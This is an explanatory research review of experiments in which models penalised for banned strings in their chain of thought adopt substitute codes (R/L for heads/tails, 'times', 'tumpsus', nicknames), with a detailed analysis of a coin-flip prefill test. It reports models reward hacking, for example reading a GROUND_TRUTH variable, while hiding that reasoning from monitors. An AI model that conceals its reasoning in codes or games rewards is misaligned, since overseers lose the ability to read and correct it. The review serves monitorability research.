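# Causal tests of whether substitute tokens in a model's reasoning carry information

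## What it means for a substitute token to carry information

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Models usually do better on problems that take several steps when they write out some working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a program can also read the chain of thought and may learn what the model is about to do.

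Training can change what appears in a model's chain of thought. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn high rewards more likely. The reward often depends only on the final answer, but a developer can also subtract from it when unwanted content appears in the chain of thought. The crudest way to do this is a banned-string penalty, which makes a deduction for each string on a list that is found there. A string-matching monitor checks only for the listed strings, so it misses synonyms and misspellings. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) write the reward as r = r_task − p_CoT, where r_task rewards a correct answer and p_CoT is the deduction for banned strings.

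In one task, the prompt gives the side a coin starts on and says whether each flip landed on the same side as the one before or on the other side. The model must name the final side. Suppose the coin starts on heads and three flips come out different, same, different. Ordinary working would be "Tails, Tails, Heads", with the answer "Heads". In one training run with "Heads" and "Tails" on the banned list, the model came to write "R" for heads and "L" for tails, so its working here would be "L, L, R". The answer would still be "Heads", because the penalty applies only to the working. The monitor finds nothing to penalise, and the model keeps getting the answer right. The letters may now carry the information that the words carried, but the model might also have answered "Heads" whatever letters it had written.

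The question arose from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model for thoughts about reward hacking, which means collecting the reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the task as intended. The thoughts vanished from the text while the hacking continued, which left open where the reasoning had gone. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, point out that the experiment did not establish that the suppressed reasoning had served any computation. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, an early write-up of the coin experiment, adds in a footnote that the hacks do not seem to have needed written reasoning at all. If so, the model lost nothing by dropping the incriminating sentences, and there may be no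 hidden message to find. Skaf and colleagues therefore picked tasks on which written reasoning substantially improves performance, and banned strings that would normally hold information critical to the solution.

### Load-bearing, vacuous and internalised reasoning

Skaf and colleagues call a chain of thought "steganographic" to a given monitor when the monitor cannot detect the reasoning and the reasoning is load-bearing, meaning that the model uses specific tokens in it to solve the task. Later authors dispute this label. The first condition depends on who or what is reading. For example, a string-matching monitor cannot detect the reasoning in "L, L, R", but a person might work it out within half a minute. The second condition depends only on the model.

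A chain of thought can fail the second condition by being vacuous or internalised. It is vacuous if the model does not use it at all. One would expect this if the reward consisted only of the penalty, since a model can avoid every banned string by writing no working. In the coin experiment, Skaf and colleagues guarded against this by deducting 2 from the reward, twice what a correct answer earned, for any response of 30 tokens or fewer. That rules out empty working, but not thirty-odd tokens of padding. Reasoning is internalised if the model needs the computation it performs while writing, but the choice of tokens does not matter for conveying information.

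"Load-bearing" also has a looser sense. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) apply it to any chain of thought whose removal makes the model's answer less likely. Internalised reasoning meets that definition. Skaf and colleagues themselves come close to the looser sense when they explain the word as "necessary for the model to complete the task". The narrow sense matters for a substitute token, because a model might need to write something before answering even if it makes no difference whether it writes R or L.

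### Four things a substitute could be

The letters in "L, L, R" could play any of three roles. They could be decoration, left over from a habit of writing one entry per flip, with the answer settled elsewhere. They could be placeholders, which give the model time to compute in its hidden layers. Or they could be load-bearing, meaning that the model works out each new side from the last letter written. Load-bearing substitutes differ in how easily an outsider can read them. Some are plain renamings that anyone who reads English can follow, such as "times" for "*", which Skaf and colleagues observed in a multiplication task. Others are private codes, such as R for heads, whose meaning was fixed in training and which ordinary language does not reveal.

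These possibilities predict different things when a researcher interferes with the token and lets the model carry on from there.

| The substitute is | Change it to another valid token | Replace it with filler of equal length | Translate it back into the banned word | Delete all the working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert decoration | Answer stays | Answer stays | Answer stays | Answer stays |
| A placeholder (internalised reasoning) | Answer stays | Answer stays | Answer stays | Accuracy falls |
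| A load-bearing plain renaming | Answer follows the new token | Accuracy falls | Answer stays | Accuracy falls |
| A load-bearing private code | Answer follows the new token | Accuracy falls | Answer stays, if the model can still use the ordinary word | Accuracy falls |

In the coin example, changing the second L to R marks the coin as heads after two flips. The third flip turns the coin over, so a model that relies on the letter should write L next and answer "Tails". If the letters are only decoration or placeholders, the model should still answer "Heads". Replacing the letter with filler removes the information without supplying a different value, so the accuracy of a model that needed the letter should fall towards its no-reasoning baseline, which is its accuracy when it must answer at once.

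The last column is included because, of the four interventions, only removing the positions can distinguish decoration from placeholders. Liu and colleagues propose a similar scheme in which they remove the written reasoning, paraphrase it, or replace it with reasoning from an unrelated task. They expect only removal to harm performance when the reasoning is internalised, and all three changes to harm it when the reasoning is encoded. Removal should do no harm when the reasoning is post-hoc, meaning that the model settled on its answer before or early in the written reasoning.

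Translating the substitute back into the banned word gives results that need more careful interpretation than those of the other interventions. The penalty applies to what the model writes and doesn't directly affect how it processes "Heads" when the word is already in the text, so the answer should stay the same. But a model trained for a long time without the word may have come to rely on the substitute letters in its later steps, and accuracy could then fall even if the translation was perfect. A fall in accuracy is therefore hard to interpret. If replacing R with "Heads" leaves the answer unchanged, that is some evidence that the researcher has read the code correctly. If replacing R with "Tails" also reverses the answer, the reading is probably correct.

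Translation also differs from paraphrase, because a translator has the codebook. A paraphraser without it can safely change "times" to "multiplied by" but cannot know what must be preserved in "L". This difference affects only the reader. The model uses the token in the same way whether it is a plain renaming or part of a private code, so a test showing that the answer follows R or L does not show that the code is hard to read.

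### Filler tokens and the placeholder possibility

The placeholder possibility is plausible because of how these models compute. Each token the model writes becomes input, and at that position the model calculates hidden values, layer by layer, that later positions can use. An extra token therefore gives the model more room for computation, whatever the token is. The token's identity also contributes, because it carries the result of one full pass through the layers into the first layer of the next pass.

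Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, separated the two contributions by making all the tokens alike. They trained a small four-layer model with 34 million parameters on 3SUM, a problem in which the model must determine whether any three digit strings in a list add up to zero in every place, counting modulo 10. With twelve short strings in the list, models trained to answer immediately reached 66% accuracy, which is close to guessing on this data. With a row of dots between question and answer, accuracy was 100%. The dots could not have carried information about the particular problem, since every problem of a given size came with the same ones. They supplied extra positions for computation. One dot's hidden values can hold the sum of a pair of inputs, and the following layer can check whether a third input cancels it. On a second task, which involved matching pairs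 after the digits had been shifted to disguise them, the best run with dots scored 93.6%, against 78.7% with no intermediate tokens and 95.1% with real written reasoning.

This was hard to teach. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71%, no better than answering immediately. They learned to use the dots only when the training data also contained written solutions that broke the problem into independent pieces. Written solutions in which each step depended on the previous one did not help. This difference is expected in theory, because dots add parallel computation but not sequential steps. A model with filler can therefore still solve only problems that are largely parallelizable (the complexity class TC⁰), whereas written intermediate results can take it beyond them. The commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, also got no benefit from filler on common benchmarks.

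The 2024 findings are out of date on that last point. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave filler to two large open models that had no special training for it. Accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. They also copied the stored hidden values at the dot positions from one problem into another with a different intermediate value, without changing the visible text. Over 409 matched pairs, this changed the answer about 35% of the time, and in 6% of cases the model gave the other problem's answer. The hidden values at the dot positions therefore held information that the visible dots did not convey. Something similar could be true of R and L.

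Their results also make the filler column of the table harder to interpret. Dots, counting sequences and the alphabet all helped to a similar degree, but on a task of recalling one fact and adding a number to it, DeepSeek V3 scored about ten points lower with scrambled sequences. Some filler is itself disruptive, so a drop after replacement could come from the disruption rather than from the loss of the original token's information.

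A model could in principle solve the coin task with placeholders, because the answer depends only on whether the number of "different side" flips is odd or even. Schulz and colleagues note that this kind of counting falls within TC⁰, so a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can do it in parallel across positions without writing down any intermediate states. Success on the task therefore does not by itself show that the model relied on the letters.

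### Why a correct code is not enough

If the letters matched the true state of the coin on every line of every problem, that would establish what R and L stand for, but not that the model uses them. The model might have worked out each state internally and then written it down. Schulz and colleagues think they saw this happen with codes they had given to models in the prompt. The models had to hide a running calculation in the formatting of an answer about something else. They encoded the first few values correctly and the rest no more accurately than chance, which the researchers take to mean that the models calculated as far as they could internally and merely recorded the results.

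There is evidence of the same gap in ordinary, unpenalised reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, on multiple-choice questions. They tried to predict each model's final answer partway through its chain of thought in three ways. They used a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's hidden values), cut the reasoning short and demanded an answer, and had another model read the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions call for recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, well before the other model could predict the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and generally improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the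 text reader's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

A successful probe may have picked up the model's next word rather than a decision, because hidden values just before a word have to contain what is needed to produce it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that in its experiments, probes could not read the final answer sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but could read it with an accuracy of 0.857 one token before. This objection is weaker for the early MMLU results, where the forced answers agreed with the probe long before any conclusion was due. It is still a reason not to rely on probing alone to decide whether a substitute token carries information.

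Models also do not always have the answer in advance. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped small Qwen models after the first step of their working on school mathematics problems. Among the problems they eventually got right, they could already give the correct answer less than 5% of the time, so the answer built up over the written steps. But when the same paper gave models a completed chain of thought, they mostly followed the answer stated in the text and did not retrace the steps. If a researcher alters an early letter and leaves the concluding line in place, the answer may therefore follow the conclusion, and the letter will wrongly appear to have had no effect.

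Intervention avoids the problem of correlation by changing only the token and keeping the question fixed. If the model had already determined the answer by other means, a different letter should make no difference. If the answer changes to the value that the new letter implies, the model must have used the letter, at least on that occasion. The direction of the change matters because almost any damage to the text can lower accuracy, but only a token that the model uses should change the answer to one particular wrong value. In the coin experiment, starting the model's reasoning with a fixed letter cut accuracy from 98% to about 55%.

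An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The token may have been inert or a placeholder. The model may also have been using the token until the researcher changed it, then switched to latent recomputation, working the value out again from the question. Schulz and colleagues add that altered text is unlike anything the model would normally have written, so the test shows only whether the model follows the written value or its internal calculation when the two disagree. In an undisturbed run they agree, and the model could be using either.

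## The substitutes models adopted when strings were penalised

Most of the evidence on substitutes that arise under a banned-string penalty comes from Skaf and colleagues. Their paper, accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, was released in June 2025 and revised that December. An earlier post by members of the team, *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, describes several of the training runs in more detail. In each task, the total reward was the task reward minus the string penalty. The prompts in the post's main runs did not ask for a code, so only the penalty gave the model an incentive to use one.

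The tasks differ in how far the substitutes departed from ordinary language and in how much information the banned string could have carried.

### Multiplication and logic puzzles

In the multiplication task, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, had to break a product into easier parts, such as working out 43 times 27 as 40 times 27 plus 3 times 27. When the researchers banned only the asterisk, the model wrote "times". In another run they also banned "times", "x", "by" and fragments such as "mult" and "prod", and the model switched to `\cdot`, the typesetting command for a raised dot. In a third run they banned around 70 possible synonyms, a list they had quickly obtained from ChatGPT, and the model used a mathematical asterisk, a separate character that looks much like the ordinary one. The post describes these three runs as representative of a larger set.

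A person who knows some mathematics can follow all three versions. The numbers also stayed visible throughout. A model that multiplies in parts probably needs its partial products, but those are digits, which the penalty didn't cover. The sign between the numbers only marks the step as multiplication rather than addition, and the layout of the working may make that obvious anyway. So the answer could depend heavily on the written working and hardly at all on whether it contains "times" or a dot.

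Skaf and colleagues conclude that the penalty leaves the model's underlying method unchanged. The model's written working in multiplication partly supports this, since it still broke the product into parts and wrote a different sign between them. But similar working may play a different role in producing the answer, and they ran no intervention on this task.

The logic task appears only in the post, which calls it a quick experiment. It used a modified version of ProntoQA, a set of puzzles about invented categories such as "tumpus" and "rompus", in which the model must chain several statements together. With "tumpus" and its plural banned, the model wrote "tumpsus". In the published example, it reasons that Polly is a tumpsus, each tumpsus is a rompus and rompuses are straight, so Polly must be straight.

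The misspelling is more likely to carry information than the multiplication sign, because it names the category whose rule the model has to apply next, and a different category could lead to a different conclusion. But the penalty did not apply to the prompt, which still stated the rules with the correct spelling. The model could have followed the chain of rules in the prompt and written "tumpsus" only as a record. The post reports no test that would distinguish between these two possibilities.

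### Stories with penalised names

Skaf and colleagues also used a theory-of-mind task, which requires reasoning about what the characters in a story think or know. They penalised a set of character names in the chain of thought. The model learned to replace the penalised names with other strings, and it also produced nicknames or filler tokens for names it had never seen in training.

This generalisation is the most distinctive result of the names experiment. The model had evidently learned something about names as a class, because memorising a replacement for each banned name would have given it nothing to put in place of a new one. A developer who penalises a few examples of some kind of content may therefore change how the model writes about the whole kind. However, the generalisation does not directly show whether the model used the nicknames to reach its answers, because a habit of avoiding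 names could spread to new stories either way.

The task score during training could offer at most indirect evidence. If it fell as the names disappeared from the reasoning and recovered as the nicknames appeared, that would suggest that the nicknames had taken over whatever function the names had served, perhaps helping the model keep track of which character knew what.

An early fall in the score followed by a recovery could also have other explanations. The task reward favours correct answers throughout, so training would push the score back up by any available route, including reasoning about the characters without writing it out. The fall could reflect general disruption, since a model that has just stopped using a class of words may produce clumsy or incomplete working. To find out whether the substitutes carry information, a researcher would have to alter a reference in the trained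 model's reasoning.

There is one report that the model did depend on the replacements, in a comment under *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a post about a different penalty experiment. A collaborator on the names task writes there that the team had recently confirmed that the replacement names can be load-bearing. The comment includes no experimental design or numbers, so it is more a reason to expect a positive result than evidence of one.

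### Coin tracking

The coin task produced the substitutes furthest from ordinary language. The model had to write down the state of the coin after each flip without using "Heads", "Tails", "H" or "T". According to *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, several runs used S for heads and D for tails. One run used P and D, and another used R and L. Another used characters that look like H and T but were not penalised, much as the multiplication model had replaced the asterisk with a similar-looking character.

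The team read S and D as states of the coin, but a reader of the post suggested that they might stand for "same" and "different". Under that reading, the letters would describe the flips, which the prompt already gives. The working would then contain no running record of the coin's state, and the model would still have to count the changes before it could answer. The two readings give different sequences whenever two changes occur in a row. A coin that starts on heads and turns over twice gives "D, S" if the letters are states and "D, D" if they are flips.

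The model that the team later tested for dependence on its code wrote L for tails and R for heads, but it also wrote S when the coin had apparently stayed on the same side. In the team's example, the entries for six flips are S, L, R, L, S, R and the answer is "Heads". The S at the fifth flip can be read only by looking back to the L before it. When the researchers supplied the first letter themselves, accuracy fell sharply. This is the only causal test that the post reports, and it covers one trained model. The S/D, P/D and look-alike codes from the other runs have no published test.

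The coin task is better than multiplication for finding substitutes that the model's answer depends on, because each L or R distinguishes between two possible states and the state differs from problem to problem. Training also failed most often on this task. The team ran its final setup three times with different random seeds, and only one run produced a model that answered correctly and avoided the banned strings. Many earlier runs had also failed.

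The team attributes the failures to a lack of exploration. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model writes during training, so a code the model never tries can't earn a reward. Some models got stuck writing "Flip 1: H, Flip 2: T" and so on, although replacing a single H with almost any other letter would have raised the reward. Successful runs often plateaued for a long time and then improved suddenly, as expected if the model had stumbled on a code and then learned it quickly. When the prompt suggested a pair of replacement words, the model learned to use them quickly and consistently.

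That explanation also accounts for the contrast with multiplication. "Times" is already a likely word in a sentence about a product, so a model will try it often, whereas R is an unlikely word for heads. The post suggests that models trained against weak monitors may tend to find solutions that rely on the ordinary meaning of words before they find arbitrary codes. It makes this claim cautiously because the tasks were narrow and the models small. A few quick runs with a 7-billion-parameter model looked much like the 3-billion-parameter ones, but one success in three seeds is too few to estimate how often a larger model would find a code.

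### Later penalty experiments

Later researchers have mostly used broader penalties than a list of strings, and few of them have tested whether the resulting text carries information.

Fabien Roger, in *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* (2025), trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and rewarded it for reasoning that another language model rated as not looking like mathematics or English. When the rater was weak, the trained model learned to write a long stretch of nonsense followed by ordinary reasoning. With a stronger rater, even after about a billion generated tokens, it either kept its reasoning readable or produced nonsense that hardly helped.

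Roger compared these runs with a model trained to answer without any reasoning. The models that wrote nonsense scored slightly higher, and he could not explain why, but the gap did not grow with training and their scores never came close to those of models with legible reasoning. The comparison indicates that the nonsense contributed little. It does not test any particular token or show whether the small advantage came from information in the text, extra positions for computation or some difference between the training runs. Roger measured performance only on training problems, and one commenter thought the model was ten to a thousand times too small to develop a useful illegible code.

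Penalising a word only in a model's final output can also remove it from the chain of thought. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports this effect in a 4-billion-parameter model that was penalised only for words in the text it wrote after its reasoning. In one task, the model had to work out which objects would set off a detector, and penalising "detector" in the output could drive the word out of the reasoning too. In another, the model could succeed only by cheating, for instance by reading the correct answer from a variable called GROUND_TRUTH in the program that checked its work. When "ground truth" was penalised in the output, the phrase almost vanished from the reasoning and the model typically wrote "answer" instead, but it continued to cheat.

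The follow-up paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, describes two mechanisms for this spillover. A model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. Also, because later tokens depend on earlier ones, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so the reward reinforces both.

"Answer" seems to be a plain renaming of "ground truth", but there is little reason to assume that the model relied on the word. A commenter on the research note observed that the cheat was easy to carry out and probably needed little or no written reasoning. There is even less reason to think "detector" carried information, because if each puzzle has just one detector, leaving out its name loses nothing. The note reports no causal test of either word.

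Strange tokens can also appear when nothing penalises particular words. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026) describes small models that kept solving school mathematics problems while filling their reasoning with fragments of code and foreign words. Some fragments resembled substitutes because they stood where a name or an opening phrase would normally go. The researchers concluded that the fragments were not needed, because the readable text around them still contained the necessary steps. That is a reasonable judgement from the transcripts, but they did not check it by removing or changing the fragments. When they penalised departures from a budget of 50 tokens, the model mostly stopped doing useful computation in its reasoning and adjusted its text to the required length.

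Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, come closer to measuring dependence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems with a flaw in the scoring, so that any negative number counted as correct. A language model monitored the reasoning for signs of cheating, and the trained model learned to write genuine-looking working and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. As a countermeasure, they added a reward for reasoning that is informative about the output. For a question x, reasoning z and output o, they estimate this as

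log π(o | z, x) − log [average of π(o | z′, x) over the sampled chains of thought z′],

where π is the probability the model assigns to the output. The value is high when the model's own reasoning makes its output much more likely than the other chains of thought sampled for the same question do. With this term in the reward, the model cheated less and its reasoning became more transparent.

The quantity applies to the whole chain of thought, so it cannot single out a substitute token. Anwar and colleagues also point out that reasoning can be informative about an output without being necessary for it, for example when the reasoning explains the answer after the fact or contains part of the answer.

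Schulz and colleagues did test whether models used their encoded values, although no string penalty had produced the codes. In their main reinforcement learning runs, the prompt described a code, and the reward rose with the share of values correctly encoded and fell as a monitor found the text more suspicious. With no monitor to satisfy, a model learned to reason in an openly strange code almost at once, which fits the view that discovering a code is harder than learning to use one. When the model had to hide a running calculation in the formatting of an unrelated answer, it still encoded only 69% of the values correctly after 760 training steps, where guessing would give 50%.

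The same model succeeded within about twenty steps when the unrelated answer was a packing problem, which leaves many arbitrary choices free to carry a code. The researchers then rewarded only the final answer in that setting. The original model stayed at chance, but a much larger one reached 100% accuracy by step 30 and encoded its intermediate values correctly without being rewarded for doing so. This is closer to the coin experiment, where the letters themselves earned no reward either. The difference is that the prompt had supplied the code.

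The table lists the substitutes that appeared under penalties, along with the one attempt that produced no useful substitute.

| Experiment | What the penalty targeted | Substitute | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication (Skaf and colleagues) | The asterisk, then longer lists of synonyms | "times", `\cdot`, a look-alike asterisk | None |
| Logic puzzles (*Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*) | "tumpus", "tumpuses" | "tumpsus" | None |
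| Stories (Skaf and colleagues) | Character names | Nicknames or filler tokens | A collaborator's comment reports a positive result without details |
| Coin tracking, tested model (*Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*) | "Heads", "Tails", "H", "T" | R and L, with S for "same" | Yes, by prefilling the first entry |
| Coin tracking, other runs (*Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*) | "Heads", "Tails", "H", "T" | S/D, P/D, look-alike H/T | None reported |
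| Cheating task (*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*) | "ground truth", in the final output only | "answer" | None reported |
| Mathematics (*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*) | Reasoning that looks like mathematics or English | No useful substitute | None on individual tokens; comparison with a model trained to answer without reasoning |

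## Prefilling a wrong code: the coin-flip test

*Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* tested whether the coin model's answers depended on its code, in which R meant heads, L meant tails and S apparently meant an unchanged side. The trained model received an ordinary coin problem with a prefill, a short opening such as "- Flip 1: R" that it had to continue as if it had written the text itself. It then wrote the entries for the remaining flips and gave an answer. The paper measured accuracy over 320 problems with each opening. The opening did not depend on the problem, so a forced R was correct for some coins and wrong for others.

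| Text placed at the start of the output | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| "- Flip 1:" | 98% |
| "- Flip 1: R" | 56% |
| "- Flip 1: L" | 55% |
| "- Flip 1: S" | 50% |

Skaf and colleagues report the same figures, but their table leaves out the S condition. This omission matters because S is the most informative of the three letters.

The bare prefill "- Flip 1:" is a control that starts the list entry but lets the model choose its own first letter. Accuracy stayed at 98%, so neither prefilling nor the list format can explain the drop of more than 40 points in the other conditions. The forced letter must be the cause, but the control cannot show whether that letter misled the model or merely confused it.

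### One trace by hand

On the team's reading of the code, the entries in their published example (S, L, R, L, S, R) fit a coin that starts on heads and whose flips come out same, different, different, different, same, different. Suppose the prefill changes the first entry to L, which marks the coin as tails when it is still on heads. The last two columns below show the predicted continuation from a model that relied on the letter, not a published transcript.

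| Flip | Result given in the prompt | Model's own entry | Coin | Entry after a forced L | Coin according to that entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | S | Heads | L (forced) | Tails |
| 2 | Different | L | Tails | R | Heads |
| 3 | Different | R | Heads | L | Tails |
| 4 | Different | L | Tails | R | Heads |
| 5 | Same | S | Tails | S | Heads |
| 6 | Different | R | Heads | L | Tails |
| Answer | | Heads | | Tails | |

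Every later step is correct given the one before it, but the coin stays on the wrong side throughout. The final side depends on the side after flip 1 and on whether the number of later changes is odd or even. The forced letter changes the first but not the second, so a wrong first state always inverts the final answer, whatever the later flips are. Few tasks have this property. In most arithmetic problems, a later step can remove the error, for instance by rounding the wrong value or multiplying it by zero.

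A forced R would not have caused a wrong answer in this example. The coin is on heads after flip 1, and a model that accepted R would go on to write L, R, L, S, R and answer "Heads".

### Why the prediction is 50% and not zero

If a wrong letter always inverts the answer, a model that always relied on the letter would score about 50% on this test. The team prefilled a fixed letter, which should be right for about half the problems. On those problems, the model would keep its usual 98% accuracy. On the rest, it would score about 2%, because it would be right only when its own mistake happened to cancel the error from the wrong letter. If the team had instead chosen a wrong letter for each problem, the model's accuracy would be close to zero.

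The same reasoning can be run backwards from the observed figures. Let *a* be the overall accuracy with a forced letter, *p* the share of problems on which the letter is true, *c* the accuracy on those problems and *w* the accuracy on the rest. Then

a = p·c + (1 − p)·w,

and with p = 0.5 and c = 0.98 this gives

w = 2a − 0.98.

The implied accuracy under a wrong letter is 14% for R, 12% for L and 2% for S. These values are calculated rather than measured. They assume that the split is even, which neither the post nor the paper reports, and that a true letter leaves accuracy at 98%.

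The even split is a mild assumption for R and L, because the coin is equally likely to be on either side after flip 1 as long as either the starting side or the first result is random. For S, the first results must be evenly divided between "same" and "different".

The split is unnecessary for R and L if the team used the same 320 problems for both letters. Exactly one of the two letters is true on each problem, so adding the two accuracies counts every problem once with a true letter and once with a false one, however many coins were on heads. The sum is 111%. If the true letters account for 98 of those points, the false ones account for 13, so the model answered correctly on about 13% of problems when given the wrong letter.

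Accuracy far below 50% is hard to get by accident. A model that had lost track of the coin would guess and be right half the time, and one that had ignored the letter and worked out the true state would be right nearly always. If each answer under a wrong letter comes either from the letter, with 2% accuracy, or from the model's own recalculation, with 98% accuracy, then the model followed the letter on about 88% of the problems where R was wrong, 90% where L was wrong and all of those where S was wrong.

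With 320 problems, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 320), or about 2.8 percentage points. The fall from 98% is at least fifteen times as large, so chance can't account for it. But the formula for *w* doubles *a*, so it also doubles the error. The implied 14%, 12% and 2% each have a standard error of between five and six points, and the differences between them deserve little weight. The observed six-point gap in accuracy between S and R is only about one and a half times its standard error if the samples were independent.

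Most of that uncertainty comes from not knowing how many of the 320 problems each letter fit. The team could presumably remove that part without running the model again, by sorting the existing answers by whether the letter fit the problem.

### Following the letter or guessing

The derivation's weak point is its assumption that the model still scores 98% when given a true letter. The coin task has only two possible answers, so a model that a forced letter had reduced to guessing would also score 50% overall, getting half the problems right whether the letters were true or false. The overall score would then make it look as if the model relied on the information in the letters, even though it had used none of it.

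Forcing the correct letter on each problem would distinguish the two accounts, as would breaking down the results by problem, but the team reports neither. They looked over some of the chains of thought and report that the model seemed to continue from the prefill as though it were correct. This would be expected if the model follows the letter, but the team presents it as an impression and gives no count.

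The S condition supplies part of the missing control. On the team's reading, the model would have written S anyway whenever the first flip left the coin on the same side. The prefill changes nothing on those problems, so accuracy there must stay close to 98%. If the model guessed on all the other problems, its overall score would be about 74%. The observed score was 50%, more than eight standard errors lower, so the model must have been wrong on nearly every problem where S was false.

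R and L are less decisive. In the published trace, the model writes a state letter only when the coin turns over. If it generally does this, it would naturally write R first only when the coin starts on tails and changes, in about a quarter of the problems. Answering those correctly and guessing on the rest would give an overall accuracy of about 62%.

| How the model treats a forced first letter | Expected accuracy with R or L | Expected accuracy with S |
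|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and works out the true state | 98% | 98% |
| Guesses unless the letter is the one it would have written | 62% | 74% |
| Takes it as the state of the coin | 50% | 50% |
| Observed | 56% and 55% | 50% |

The observed values for R and L fall between the last two predictions, a little over two standard errors from guessing and about two from complete reliance. The model may have followed R and L on most problems but failed on some where the letter did not fit its usual code. For example, it would normally never write R after a coin that started on heads, because R would mean that the coin had changed to heads. S can be the first entry for either starting side. This would explain why S produced the lowest accuracy, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

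The argument from S depends on the team's reading of the code, and they say only that the letters appear to have those meanings. It also assumes that the model writes S at flip 1 reasonably often, but the guessing account would be hard to defend even if S were much rarer than assumed. Guessing would yield 50% overall only if the model wrote S first on almost no problems, and the published trace begins with S.

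In the figure that illustrates the task, however, Skaf and colleagues describe a code of two letters, R and L. If the model had used just those two, each would have been its natural first entry on about half of the problems, and guessing on the rest would have produced 74% for R and L as well. The actual results for R and L, 56% and 55%, would then be strong evidence against guessing, even without the S result. Some evidence therefore favours following under either description, but it comes from different rows of the table. Under the two-letter description, S would be a foreign symbol, and a score of 50% with it could easily reflect confusion.

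A simpler test would be to check, for each problem, whether the answer under R was the opposite of the answer under L. This would need no codebook and no assumption about the split. A model that relied fully on the letter would reverse its answer every time. The published totals put an upper limit on how often this happened. When the two answers are opposite, exactly one is correct, so if they had always been opposite, the two accuracies would have added up to 100%, but they add up to 111%. If the problems were the same in both conditions, the model must have answered at least 11% of them correctly under both letters, so the letter can have reversed the answer on at most 89%. The totals don't give a useful lower limit, so the individual answers would be worth publishing.

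### What a first-position edit can reach

The team edited only the first entry, where an error should be easiest to correct. The model can compute the true state after flip 1 from the starting side and one flip result, both of which are in the prompt. On most problems it apparently did not correct the error, which makes the result more impressive in one respect. In a later study of codes that had been taught or prompted, Schulz and colleagues found that some trained models did recompute the true value when the error came in the first few positions.

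But the first entry, together with the prompt, also determines every later entry. A model could read the first letter, count the later changes internally, and combine the two to get the answer, writing L, R, L and so on only as a record. A wrong first letter would invert this model's answer as reliably as that of a model that worked out each letter from the one before. Both models' later entries would agree with the wrong start, so inspecting them would not show which model we had.

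Such a model is plausible. Schulz and colleagues report that the much larger models they prompted could nearly solve ten-step problems of this type without written reasoning. We don't know how well the 3-billion-parameter coin model does without writing, because the team did not include a no-reasoning baseline. The prefill test therefore supports the claim that the first letter carried information, but showing that the whole sequence worked as a running record would require injecting errors at later positions.

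The result may not hold for the other coin runs. A different run could have produced a model that writes its code but does not read it, since the reward does not favour reading the code as long as the answers are right and the banned strings are absent.

### The missing comparison with an unpenalised model

Skaf and colleagues claim that the penalty leaves the model's underlying method unchanged, but the prefill experiment tested only a model trained with the penalty. To support the claim, one would train the same model on the same coin task without the penalty, let it write "Heads" and "Tails", and force "- Flip 1: Heads" on every problem. If accuracy fell to around 50% there too, the two models would depend on their first entry to a similar degree. If it stayed near 98%, the penalty would have coincided with a change in how the model reached its answers.

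Although language models generally continue from whatever text they are given, the ordinary model would not necessarily follow the wrong word. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) found that how often models follow an error varies a great deal. They took problems that ordinary, unpenalised models had answered correctly in several written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 9-billion-parameter model, followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in 64.5% on a harder set of multistep arithmetic problems. Across all their datasets, the rate was 33.5% for errors a quarter of the way through the reasoning and 22.5% for errors three-quarters of the way through.

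Jia and Mu explain most of this variation by how hard the task is for the model, which they measure by its normal accuracy. By that measure, the coin task is easier for its model, which scored 98%, than GSM8K is for Gemma, which scored 86.5%. Yet Gemma ignored nearly every error on GSM8K, while the coin model seems to have followed a wrong letter about nine times in ten. This may be because the coin model's working gave it less information for correcting an error. A step in a school mathematics problem usually includes words that recall the question, while an entry in the coin model's list is a single letter. Training had also rewarded the coin model thousands of times for getting the right answer from such lists.

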